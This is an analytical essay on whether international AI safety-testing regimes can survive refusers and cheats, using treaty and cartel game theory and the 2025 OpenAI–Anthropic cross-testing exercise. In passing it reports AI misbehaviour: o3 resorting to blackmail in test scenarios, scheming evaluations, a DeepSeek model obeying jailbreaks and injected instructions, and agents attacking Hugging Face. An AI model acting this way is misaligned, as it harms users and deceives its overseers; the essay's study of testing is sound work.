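Estimates of how far the Chinese models trail vary. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, put the gap to the leading models at three to six months when it released its V4 model in April, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Khanna gave the same range in August, qualified with "potentially". ChinaTalk's estimate is longer, at seven to nine months. Part of the progress may rest on American hardware. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips, though an accusation from a rival government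 is not proof.

China may also restrict what its developers can share. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and doesn't cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. If the final rules match the draft, a Chinese developer could probably still let foreign testers question a closed model online. But a thorough test may require the model itself, and the developer might need Beijing's permission to send it. A willing Chinese developer would then depend on its government much as Anthropic did in September.

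### What decides the damage

A refuser does little harm while its models are too weak to be dangerous. If hacking becomes a serious threat at a certain level of ability, a refuser a year behind the members won't pose that threat until a year after they reach that level. How serious the threat is then depends partly on whether one untested model is enough to cause the harm.

Accidents are the more hopeful case. Suppose ten developers each run a model with a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster by escaping control, and that testing cuts this to 0.2%. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the accidents are independent.)

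- With no testing, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 18%.
- If all ten developers test, it falls to about 2%.
- If nine test and one refuses, it is just under 4%.

The refuser accounts for about half of the risk that remains, but the nine members have still removed most of the original danger.

Deliberate misuse is different because the attacker can choose the model. If nine models won't help make a biological weapon and an equally capable tenth will, the attacker uses the tenth. Testing the other nine does little more than inconvenience the attacker. An open-weight model is especially useful to an attacker, who can run it privately with no company watching for suspicious requests.

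Other harms grow with the number of people who use a model. If a chatbot subtly manipulates its users, a developer that refuses testing and has 5% of the world's chatbot users can mislead roughly that share. For harms like this, a regime that covers the most popular models provides most of its benefit even if several small developers stay out.

It also matters whether the refuser can keep developing AI without the members' technology. A developer that trains on the outputs of members' models, or runs on chips that members' companies design, will find it hard to pull ahead of them and has something to lose if they cut it off. A refuser with its own chips and methods is more dangerous, because it can keep advancing when members slow down.

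### How long a six-month lead lasts

Suppose the members of a regime are six months ahead of a refuser, both sides need six months to build each new generation of models, and testing delays the members by two months per generation. An independent refuser works at its own pace, but one that depends on copying can match each generation only six months after the members have it.

| Generations after the start | Members have it in month | Independent refuser has it in month | Members' lead | Copying refuser has it in month | Members' lead |
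|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 months | 6 | 6 months |
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 4 months | 14 | 6 months |
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 2 months | 22 | 6 months |
| 3 | 24 | 24 | none | 30 | 6 months |

The members lose their lead over an independent refuser after three generations and are two months behind after four. They can go on testing indefinitely and keep their lead over a refuser that copies them.

Chinese developers are probably somewhere in between. If American companies stopped the copying and the gap grew to the 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk estimated, members losing two months per generation would take six or seven generations to lose their lead. If instead the gap is only three months and Chinese developers no longer need to copy, the members would fall behind during the second generation.

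The table's figures also depend on members being unable to build on a model until its tests are finished. If they can use it internally in the meantime, each release comes two months late but work on the next generation starts on time. The members' lead in released models then drops from six months to four and stays there, while their lead in internal models remains six months.

Anyone designing a regime therefore faces a tradeoff over internal use. If the rules allow it before testing is done, members lose little of their lead, but the most capable models can go untested for months. If the rules forbid it until the tests are done, developers can't use untested models internally, but the lead starts to shrink as in the table.

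A shorter wait makes the choice easier. Even if each day of waiting delayed progress by a full day, a six-month lead would last about 13 model generations with Anthropic's 14-day wait, and two or three with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The actual delay would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

The members' lead over a refuser gives defenders time. Once testers find that a member's model can break into widely used software, the software's makers have until the refuser catches up to repair the weaknesses. Anthropic tried something like this with the first Mythos model in April 2026, when it warned that the model was adept at finding such weaknesses and limited access to selected partners. A few months can be enough to fix a program, though perhaps not to prepare hospitals for a new biological weapon.

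Defenders can prepare for a danger only once they know about it. If a developer keeps a model and its test results secret for two months, defenders get four months' warning instead of six. When the US government secures American systems before it lets British testers see a model, British banks and hospitals also lose some of their warning time.

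## When an agreement holds together despite outsiders

When some developers refuse to join a testing regime, it survives only if its members would rather keep testing than leave, because nobody can force them to stay. The economist Scott Barrett points out in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, that one country can take another to the International Court of Justice, but the accused doesn't have to defend itself, and nobody can make it accept a punishment. Agreements between states therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member keeps the agreement because it prefers to.

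### The advantage of staying outside

The theory of such agreements draws on research into price-fixing. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) studies an industry in which some firms form a cartel and cut their output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price without cutting their output, so each outsider earns more than each member. In 1950, the economist George Stigler noticed the same problem with mergers, writing that the promoter of a merger could expect other firms to offer "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

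But when a member leaves a cartel, the price falls for everyone, including the firm that left. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a finite number of identical firms can always form a cartel that meets both conditions. Their proof starts with one firm and adds others one at a time for as long as the next firm would gain by joining. The last firm to join has no reason to leave, because it gained by joining, and no remaining outsider would gain by following it.

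The stable cartel may be tiny, though. In their worked example it has three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

Economists still define a stable treaty by these two conditions, as in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026). Testing resembles the cartel's cut in output because members bear the cost and outsiders share the benefit.

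### Ten equal parties

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a simple model of treaties. In an example with ten equal parties, each one that takes part gives up 10 units and provides a benefit of 3 units to every party, including those that stay outside. For AI, the parties taking part would accept testing and delay, and the benefit would be a lower chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

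| Parties taking part | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | (none outside) |

A group needs at least four members to gain by acting, since each member then gets 4 × 3 − 10 = 2. If one of the four leaves, the other three would get −1 each by carrying on, so they stop, and the leaver gets 0 instead of 2. All four therefore stay. A fifth party would get 5 by joining, but it already gets 12 outside, so it doesn't join. The ten parties together gain 80, compared with 200 if all of them acted.

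A group of all ten would be better for everyone than a group of four, but it isn't stable. If one party leaves, the other nine carry on because they still get 17 each by doing so, and the leaver's result rises from 20 to 27. The group of four is stable only because it would end if any one party left.

The model doesn't determine which four parties join. Everyone would rather be one of the six outsiders, and Barrett shows that if the parties decide in turn, the first six refuse and the last four have to join. So a party gains by refusing early and convincingly. A government that publicly rules out joining a testing regime may mean it, or may be hoping the others will go ahead without it.

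The fifth party stays out because it gets the full benefit whether or not it joins. A benefit that only members receive, such as a chance to examine rivals' models, could persuade it to join.

### Why large agreements often achieve little

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such agreements do little to improve on having no cooperation when many countries share the resource. Large agreements tend to be stable only where there isn't much to gain from them. In the ten-party model, the stable group is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Keeping the cost at 10 and changing the benefit gives these results:

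| Benefit to every party from each member | Size of stable group | Total gain with that group | Total gain if all ten join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 35 | 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

With a benefit of 1.05, all ten parties join because the agreement stops being worthwhile if one leaves, and each gains 0.5. With a benefit of 6, any two parties gain by acting, so a larger group can't credibly threaten to stop when somebody leaves, and only two join. Those two still do more good than the ten in the first row, but the parties as a whole miss four fifths of what they could have gained.

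The example in the FAO report also has ten countries, but the countries can choose how much pollution to cut. Three sign, which raises the total net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would have raised it to 200,000. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, works through a similar model in which no more than three countries join, whatever the costs and benefits.

Many real treaties are far larger than this, and nearly every country has joined the Paris climate agreement. One possible reason is that a large treaty may require little more of its members than they would have done anyway. The AI agreements so far fit this explanation. Members of the International Network don't have to act on test results, so their joining is weak evidence that they would stay if membership meant delaying their own companies' releases.

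Harstad also describes ways a demanding treaty could attract more members. In one model, when a country stays out, the others sign only a short-term agreement. They then invest less in clean technology, because a country that has already invested can expect a tighter emissions limit in the next negotiation. The lower investment hurts the absent country too, so fewer countries stay out. An AI equivalent might be a one-year testing agreement under which members put off building expensive shared laboratories until a missing power joins. But this would put pressure only on a refuser that wanted the safety those laboratories would bring.

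### Few parties, unequal and able to cheat

There is more hope for an agreement on AI than for one on climate because it would involve only a small number of frontier developers and governments. In Barrett's model, two parties that would both gain by acting together can always sustain an agreement, because neither can leave without ending it.

How much each party contributes can matter more than how many parties there are. Say that two of the ten parties are home to the most capable models. Taking part costs each of these two 10 and gives every party 8. The other eight pay only 1 each, and each gives every party 0.2. (These numbers are invented too, and nobody pays anyone else to join.)

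The two large parties gain 6 each by acting together, and even without the small parties they provide 140 of the 148 that all ten could gain. If one of them refuses, the other stops too, because it would get back at most 9.6 for the 10 it puts in, even with all eight small parties on board. Those eight can provide no more than 8 by themselves. On these numbers, an agreement between the United States and China alone would achieve nearly all the possible gain, and one that included everybody except China would achieve very little.

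Secret cheating is harder to fit into Barrett's theory, which assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. Under that assumption, a treaty that deters members from leaving also deters them from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do to the others is behave as if it had left. But a developer can join a testing regime, submit some of its models and secretly keep its best one for internal use.

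In the stable group of four, a member that secretly cheats gets 9 a year instead of 2, because it saves its payment of 10 and loses only the benefit of 3 that its own testing would have brought it. When the others find out, they stop testing too, and everyone gets 0. An honest member would collect 20 over ten years, and a cheat gets more than that if it stays hidden for a little over two years. Harstad makes the same point about climate treaties, where keeping members honest can be harder than getting them to join.

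### When the least careful developer sets the danger

In the ten-party model, every member adds something to everyone's safety. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that shared benefits don't always add up like this. Everyone may get only as much protection as the least careful party provides (a weakest-link rule), or everyone may benefit from the single best effort (a best-shot rule).

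Accidents with AI are closest to the ordinary case. Deliberate misuse is closer to the weakest-link case, because the attacker can pick a model whose developer refused testing. One refuser can therefore make a regime nearly worthless against misuse while leaving it useful against accidents.

Suppose taking part still costs each of the ten parties 10, but everyone gets 30 if all ten take part and nothing otherwise. With full participation, each still ends up with 20. If nine take part, each of the nine loses 10 and nobody is safer.

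No party can free ride here, because a party that skips its own tests destroys its own protection too. This is why Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods less than ordinary ones. But each party has to trust all the others. Giving up 10 for a chance at 30 makes sense only if that chance is above one third. If each of the other nine independently has a 90% chance of taking part, the chance that all nine do is 39%, which is just enough. At 85% each, it falls to 23%, and a sensible party stays out even though it would like the agreement to work.

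*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) draws a related distinction for AI that builds better AI. If each party that starts such a project adds to the risk, the parties can be in a prisoner's dilemma. If the first project already brings all of the risk, they can be in a stag hunt. To illustrate the second case, suppose that a party gains 1 by starting, and that everyone loses 1.5 once anyone has started. A party that starts gets −0.5 whether or not the other does. A party that holds back gets 0 if the other also holds back, but −1.5 if the other starts. Neither wants to start first, but once one has started, the other does better by starting too. A refuser that starts a project therefore also removes the members' reason for restraint.

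The pure weakest-link rule overstates the risk of misuse while the refuser's models are too weak to be dangerous. The members' testing comes closest to being worthless when the refuser is only a few months behind and publishes its weights.

The other parties may also be able to pay a reluctant one to join. Caparrós and Finus (2016) studied weakest-link problems such as money laundering, where criminals can use the country with the laxest rules. They found that when countries differ, cooperation fails without payments between them, but with the right payments even an agreement that includes everyone can be stable. Suppose one of the ten parties values full participation at only 6 instead of 30, so it would lose 4 by joining. The other nine could pay it a total of 5, or about 0.56 each, and each still keep more than 19. But this gives every party a reason to pretend to be reluctant, and a state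 that wants an untested model as a weapon might ask for more than the others would pay.

Some of what testers produce follows the best-shot rule, so developers who refuse to take part can't spoil it. If one institute discovers how to detect a dangerous ability and publishes the method, everyone can use it. Getting someone to fund the work is hard because each party can wait for another to do it, and Hirshleifer found that people neglect best-shot goods more than ordinary ones. But the work sometimes gets done anyway, as when Britain built its Inspect testing software and let other institutes use it.

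### Waiting until enough have joined

A party may want an agreement but be afraid to sign first. In the basic ten-party model, three parties that went ahead without a fourth would each lose 1. A minimum-participation clause removes this risk because the agreement binds nobody until a set number have joined, in this case four.

Setting the number at ten would not work, because nobody would believe that a single refusal would end the agreement. If the parties did believe it, each would choose between 20 if it joins and 0 if it refuses, and all ten should join. But if one party refused, the other nine could drop the clause, go ahead and get 17 each, and the refuser would get 27. Barrett counts a threat as credible only if the members would still want to carry it out when the time came, and in this example only a clause set at four meets that test. He also notes that most treaties end up with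 more members than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses mainly help willing countries to coordinate and do little to deter free riders.

When everyone's safety depends on the weakest link, a clause that puts the agreement into force only if all ten parties join is credible. Nine parties that went ahead without the tenth would lose 10 each, so they would stop. The clause also saves them from paying for tests that protect nobody. But it can't make a determined refuser join, and it lets that refuser block the agreement for everyone else.

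A clause setting when an AI agreement takes effect would have to depend on something other than the number of members, since a few parties build nearly all of the most capable models. It could name the countries or companies whose membership matters most. Anthropic, for example, could promise to extend its 14-day wait to 60 days once its main American rivals had made the same promise. For an agreement between countries, the hard choice is whether to name China. Naming it would let Beijing stop the agreement from ever taking effect, but if China is left out, the other members may have to test while a capable rival does not.

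### What the first to cheat stands to gain

Even an agreement joined by every major power would last only as long as none of them expected to gain by secretly breaking it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worked out how tempting it would be to cheat. They propose fitting AI chips with a secure processor that can provide evidence of what the chip has done, or block uses that break agreed rules.

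They model two equal powers that have agreed on rules for AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one side breaks it, the other does the same as soon as it finds out, and the two race. The race may end in a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both. Otherwise the winner gets more than 1 and the loser gets 0. The side that cheats first can therefore expect:

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × its own chance of winning

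The agreement is stable as long as the expected payoff from cheating is less than 1, the value of keeping the agreement. That payoff is the cheat's chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning and the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie suggest a value of 1.5 for winning and a 10% chance of catastrophe, so cheating first is worthwhile only with at least a 74% chance of winning. If inspectors catch the cheat quickly, its chance of winning stays close to 50% and its expected payoff is only about 0.68, so it does better to keep the agreement. If it can work in secret until its chance reaches 80%, its expected payoff is 1.08 and the agreement fails.

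The 74% threshold depends heavily on how much each side wants to win. If winning is worth 2, cheating is the better choice at anything above 56%. The model also treats losing to a rival as equal to a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge can make cheating look less attractive than it is. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 74% to 68%.

The same calculation applies to joining. They argue that even a power with an 80% chance of winning the race might join under plausible assumptions. With the values they suggest, however, it would stay out, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it and the agreement only 1. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the weaker side made concessions that raised the agreement's value enough. This matters for the United States, which has the lead and whose president has refused to slow down.

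The model has only two players, so it leaves out refusers. A refuser that is catching up makes the agreement less valuable to its members, because it might overtake them while they test. If that lowers the value of keeping the agreement from 1 to 0.65, and nothing else changes, each member does better by cheating even with a 50% chance of winning. Faster detection wouldn't help at that point. In the earlier example, an independent refuser erased a six-month lead in two years, so two members could have good reason to keep the agreement in the first year and break it in the third, even if the inspections stayed the same.

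## Would rivals join in order to examine each other's models?

A look at rivals' models is the natural candidate for a benefit that could outweigh the temptation to free ride. For it to hold a testing regime together by itself, five things have to be true:

1. Examining a rival's model yields valuable knowledge.
2. Outsiders can't get that knowledge.
3. It is worth more than what a member reveals when rivals examine its own models.
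4. Its value lasts, so members stay.
5. The knowledge makes the world safer.

Elon Musk has come closest to proposing that rivals examine each other's models. In July 2026 he suggested that leading developers get a week or two with each other's new models before release, so that "competitors can keep each other honest", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem a rival had reported. By September his proposed participants were xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" Chinese companies. Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față* reported that none of xAI's rivals had agreed, though Musk thought China probably would.

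### What OpenAI and Anthropic learned in 2025

Two of those rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already tried something similar. In the early summer of 2025, each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. They tested only models already on sale. Each used the other's API, the paid connection that lets any programmer's software send questions to a model. Each also relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the tests could run.

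Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that the most laborious part used a version of Claude that rarely refuses requests. This version played the user, invented situations and drew the model being tested into long conversations, which another copy of Claude then scored.

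Overall, o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with harmful tasks, such as planning a terrorist attack, and a simple direct request was usually enough. In a separate set of invented scenarios where the model could resort to blackmail, o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to change the scenario for those two models, so their figures aren't comparable with those for the other models.

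OpenAI tested the two Claude models in four areas:

- **Conflicting instructions.** Both Claude models got perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret from a user who tried to extract it, and so did o3.
- **Jailbreaks.** The Claude models scored a little lower than o3 and o4-mini on the main test. When OpenAI's staff read the answers, they put most of the gap down to mistakes by the automatic grader.
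- **Made-up facts.** The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, and they were often wrong when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less and invented more.
- **Scheming.** Sonnet 4 and o3 did best. Opus 4 did worse when it was allowed to reason before answering.

Both companies found the exercise useful, mostly for what they learned about themselves. Bowman and colleagues write that OpenAI's results taught Anthropic about its own models' limitations, and that testing OpenAI's models helped Anthropic improve its tools. The lessons that OpenAI (2025) lists come from Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models. For example, OpenAI had already found that its reasoning models behaved better than its other models, and now a competitor had found the same.

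If much of the value lies in having somebody else examine your model, a developer can get it without letting a rival in, which weakens the first step of the argument that rivals would join. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can get model versions saved during training, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it had none of these and couldn't see the models' private reasoning.

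Neither report describes a fix that the company made only because of its rival's tests. OpenAI said the weaknesses that Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. Anthropic said its next model, Opus 4.1, was better at resisting misuse, but it didn't credit OpenAI for the improvement.

### The contract that left out unreleased models

The two companies have not published a second exercise. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that they had come close to agreeing on further tests, this time under a legally binding contract. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* places the negotiations early in the year and says that one person familiar with them didn't know whether the companies had completed the deal before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing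 deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the talks as ongoing in September. Both companies declined to comment.

Under the draft, each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise to keep none of the other's data. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* adds that unreleased models were excluded. So even two companies that had already tested each other once, and had lawyers working on a binding contract, planned to show each other only what a paying customer could see, apart perhaps from relaxed filters.

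Anthropic had never expected much more. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that closely coordinated exercises would remain a small part of the company's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and testers have to work with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use could reach more developers with less effort.

### What outsiders can see without joining

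A government that wants to test Chinese models usually doesn't need China's permission. In September 2025 the US testing centre, CAISI, published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, which makes its weights public. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing.

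The centre later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, though less capable than the leading American models. None of the developers had to consent to these tests, or to the later joint American and British tests of Kimi K3.

Closed models are harder to examine because their developer can cut off a customer's access. Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, the same month the joint results came out, according to *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. The dispute concerned a different OpenAI team from the one that ran the safety tests. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools in breach of its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing services. It also said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A guaranteed right to test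 could therefore have some value even for released models, though a rival can also read the results that independent testers publish.

The benefits that only members could receive are therefore narrower than "examining rivals' models" suggests:

| Type of model | What an outsider can do now | What membership could add |
|---|---|---|
| Released, open-weight | Download it, test it and alter it | Records of how the developer trained and tested it |
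| Released, closed | Question it as a customer, unless the developer objects | A guaranteed right to test, with safeguards reduced |
| Finished but unreleased | Wait for the launch | An early look, perhaps a week or two |
| In internal use only | Almost nothing | Knowledge that the model exists and what it can do |

Developers rarely share anything from the last two rows with a rival. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they don't share unreleased models there.

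The one partial exception has been Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected partners the first Mythos model. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which build their own models. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, calls the access exclusive to members, which is the kind of benefit the argument depends on. But the partners joined to use the model to protect their software, and Anthropic chose who could join and didn't get their unreleased models in return. Glasswing is better evidence that companies want access to a powerful model than that they would give others access to their own to get it.

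If the United States and China agreed to open their finished models to each other's testers, China would gain more, because American testers can already download many of China's best models, while the best American models are closed. This imbalance would last at least until Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights. The United States would have a selfish reason to sign only if the deal also covered unreleased models, internal use or training records, which both countries guard most closely.

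### What a member gives away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) identifies three dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. The work can advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. How serious these dangers are depends on what the two sides do together. The paper suggests that research on shared protocols and ways to verify agreements could be suitable for rivals, since neither side has to hand over its best model.

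Cross-testing can involve all three dangers. A tester that works hard to bring out a model's full hacking ability may learn techniques for improving its own model. Even a shallow test shows how good a rival's next product is and roughly when it will go on sale. A tester that finds a way past a model's safeguards could keep it for later use.

The tester can also give away secrets. To test a rival's model, a company has to send it the test questions, which the rival can record and use to train future models to pass. The tester loses less if it publishes its tests anyway, as Anthropic did with some of its own.

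Developers worry most that rivals will copy a model by training on its answers. Such copying has become a bitter dispute between countries and between American companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April the White House promised in a memo to share information about foreign copying with American companies. Musk, who wants developers to open their models to each other, seemed to admit in the spring that xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own.

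Rivals might use a safety test as cover for copying, and a limit on the number of questions wouldn't cleanly separate the two. Anthropic's main scores for misuse in the 2025 exercise came from about 1,000 conversations with 16 replies each and 250 with 40 replies each, or about 26,000 replies. If Anthropic collected that many from each of the four OpenAI models, the total was just over 100,000. That is less than 1% of the 16 million exchanges in its later accusation of copying, but it attributed only about 150,000 of those to DeepSeek.

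The content of the questions matters more. Answers about blackmail in an imaginary office would do little to improve a competitor's coding model, but a test of hacking ability draws out the skilled work that a competitor would want to copy. The draft contract's promise to keep no data would help if each company could check that the other had kept it, though the testers would still remember what they had seen.

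Followers gain more than leaders from examining each other's models. A follower that examines the leader's next model learns what is possible and which problems to work on. The leader mostly learns that it is still ahead and by how much, which helps it judge how much time it has for testing.

The companies' positions in September 2026 fit this pattern. Musk, who wanted cross-testing, had conceded in July that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. In August a portfolio manager interviewed for Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) said that xAI and Meta hadn't caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic preferred independent evaluators, who can look inside a model without working for a competitor. This is only suggestive, because Musk may sincerely believe that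 competitors make the best testers. He told his interviewer in July that government officials would find it hard to judge whether a model was safe to release.

A deeper problem is that much of the knowledge is valuable only because it helps one company against another. If seeing Anthropic's next model lets xAI win customers worth $1 billion from Anthropic, xAI gains only what Anthropic loses. If two equal companies gave each other this access, their gains and losses would roughly cancel out, and both would have paid for the testing. Both gain only from knowledge that helps each without hurting the other, such as a new way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers. But companies can publish that kind of knowledge, and then outsiders get it too.

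Cooperation also carries legal risk in the United States. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk's SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrict competition. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI down, and their evidence is what the companies' leaders said in public. The suit is about the pace of development rather than testing, but a company that shows rivals its next model also reveals something about its release plans. In December 2024 the federal government withdrew its guidelines on which kinds of cooperation between competitors were safe, and according to aicentral it had not replaced them by July 2026.

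Congress may create a narrow exemption from competition law for safety work. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, a proposal from Senators Banks and Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. As described, the proposal would more clearly protect a warning about a dangerous model than routine access to every model before release.

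### How long the benefit lasts

Knowledge about any one model goes out of date within months, which may help the regime keep its members. Developers keep releasing new models, so a member that left would soon know only about its rivals' old ones. For example, a rival with a standing right to examine Google's four Gemini 4 models would have had a reason to stay through all four releases.

However, under Musk's plan, members would see a model only one or two weeks before everyone else. After that, any outsider could buy access, or download the weights if the developer published them. The early look might help a company that was about to set its prices or its own release date, but it is less likely to justify delaying all of the company's own models.

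Members can also reduce the benefit for one another by withholding models. If each developer submits only what it is about to sell and keeps its strongest models for internal use, as AI companies increasingly do, members see only their rivals' weaker models. A member that suspects others of withholding also has a reason to withhold more itself, because otherwise it would show its best models and get less in return.

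There is little evidence so far that the chance to examine each other's models keeps rivals taking part. The 2025 exercise took some staff time at each company and exposed no unreleased model, and both companies called it valuable. More than a year later, they had not published another. They may have been too busy or held up by legal worries, but companies that badly wanted to see more of each other's models would probably have overcome those obstacles.

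### Does knowing more about a rival make the race safer?

A regime that shows rivals each other's models could put everyone in more danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They found that danger can rise as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

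In the model, each team has a random level of skill between zero and some maximum. Each team then chooses how careful to be, from 0, where its AI would certainly cause a disaster, to 1, where the AI would be perfectly safe. Care slows a team down, so the model subtracts it from skill, and the team with the highest result wins. Only the winner's level of care affects everyone's safety.

Suppose two teams each consider losing as bad as a disaster. If they know each other's skill, the weaker team will give up all caution to win, because a disaster would be no worse for it than losing. The stronger team can then be only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.1, it chooses a care level just under 0.1, which means about a 90% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be perfectly safe and still win.

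Solving the two-team model for three situations gives these average chances of disaster:

| Situation | Teams know nobody's skill | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill ranges from 0 to 1, and losing is as bad as disaster | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill ranges from 0 to 4, and losing is as bad as disaster | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Skill ranges from 0 to 1, and a rival's safe win is worth half as much as one's own | 0% | 56% | 42% |

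All three situations are safest when developers don't know how good any of the models are, including their own. But real developers already know roughly how good their own models are, so cross-testing would move them from the third column to the fourth. This move leaves the average danger unchanged in the first situation, nearly triples it in the second and reduces it in the last. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later paper by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, also found that information about rivals doesn't always make a race more dangerous.

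The averages don't show that, once both teams know both levels of skill, the danger is greatest when the teams are closely matched. The leading American companies are, so examining each other's models would often confirm that the race was close and that a little less caution might win it. A test showing that a Chinese developer was well behind could reduce the danger, if the American companies responded by slowing down.

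The model also leaves out the most useful thing a safety test can find, which is how dangerous carelessness is. Its teams know this from the start, but real developers disagree about it. In the earlier example of two labs choosing whether to race, racing against a careful rival raised the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, and a lab did better by racing as long as its own loss in a disaster was below 40. If tests convinced both labs that the true figure was 20 points, a lab would do better by racing only if its loss was below 20. A lab that stood to lose 30 would have raced before the tests, but would now hold back if its rival did.

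So what the testers report matters as much as whether they get access. Developers who see a ranking of their models learn how hard they have to race. A finding that a model tried to escape from its test environment gives both developers a reason to be careful, and sharing it doesn't require revealing which model scored higher on anything else. If developers join to see how good their rivals' models are, the regime will be under pressure to provide the ranking.

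### How large a group could this motive hold together?

The ten-party example from Barrett's theory can show how much the motive would achieve if it worked. As before, a party that takes part gives up 10 and provides a benefit of 3 to every party, member or not. If each member also gains 1 for every other member it can examine, after subtracting what it gives away when the others examine it, each member of a group of ten gains an extra 9.

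| Members | Each member gets without cross-testing | Each member gets with it | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 11 | 17 | 18 |
| 8 | 14 | 21 | 21 |
| 9 | 17 | 25 | 24 |
| 10 | 20 | 29 | 27 |

Without cross-testing, the only stable group had four members. With it, groups of three and ten are both stable. Three parties stay together because if one left, the other two would stop and nobody would get anything. A fourth party prefers to stay out because it gets 9 outside the group and only 5 inside.

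Unlike a small group, a group of ten is stable without anyone threatening to end the agreement. A party that leaves saves 10 by not taking part and loses the 3 that its own testing brought it, for a gain of 7. But it also loses access to its nine rivals' models, which is worth 9, so leaving makes it 2 worse off overall.

Once eight parties have joined, the other two each do better by joining too. With exactly eight members, each member is indifferent between staying and leaving. A group of four to seven shrinks back to three, because each member would gain by leaving.

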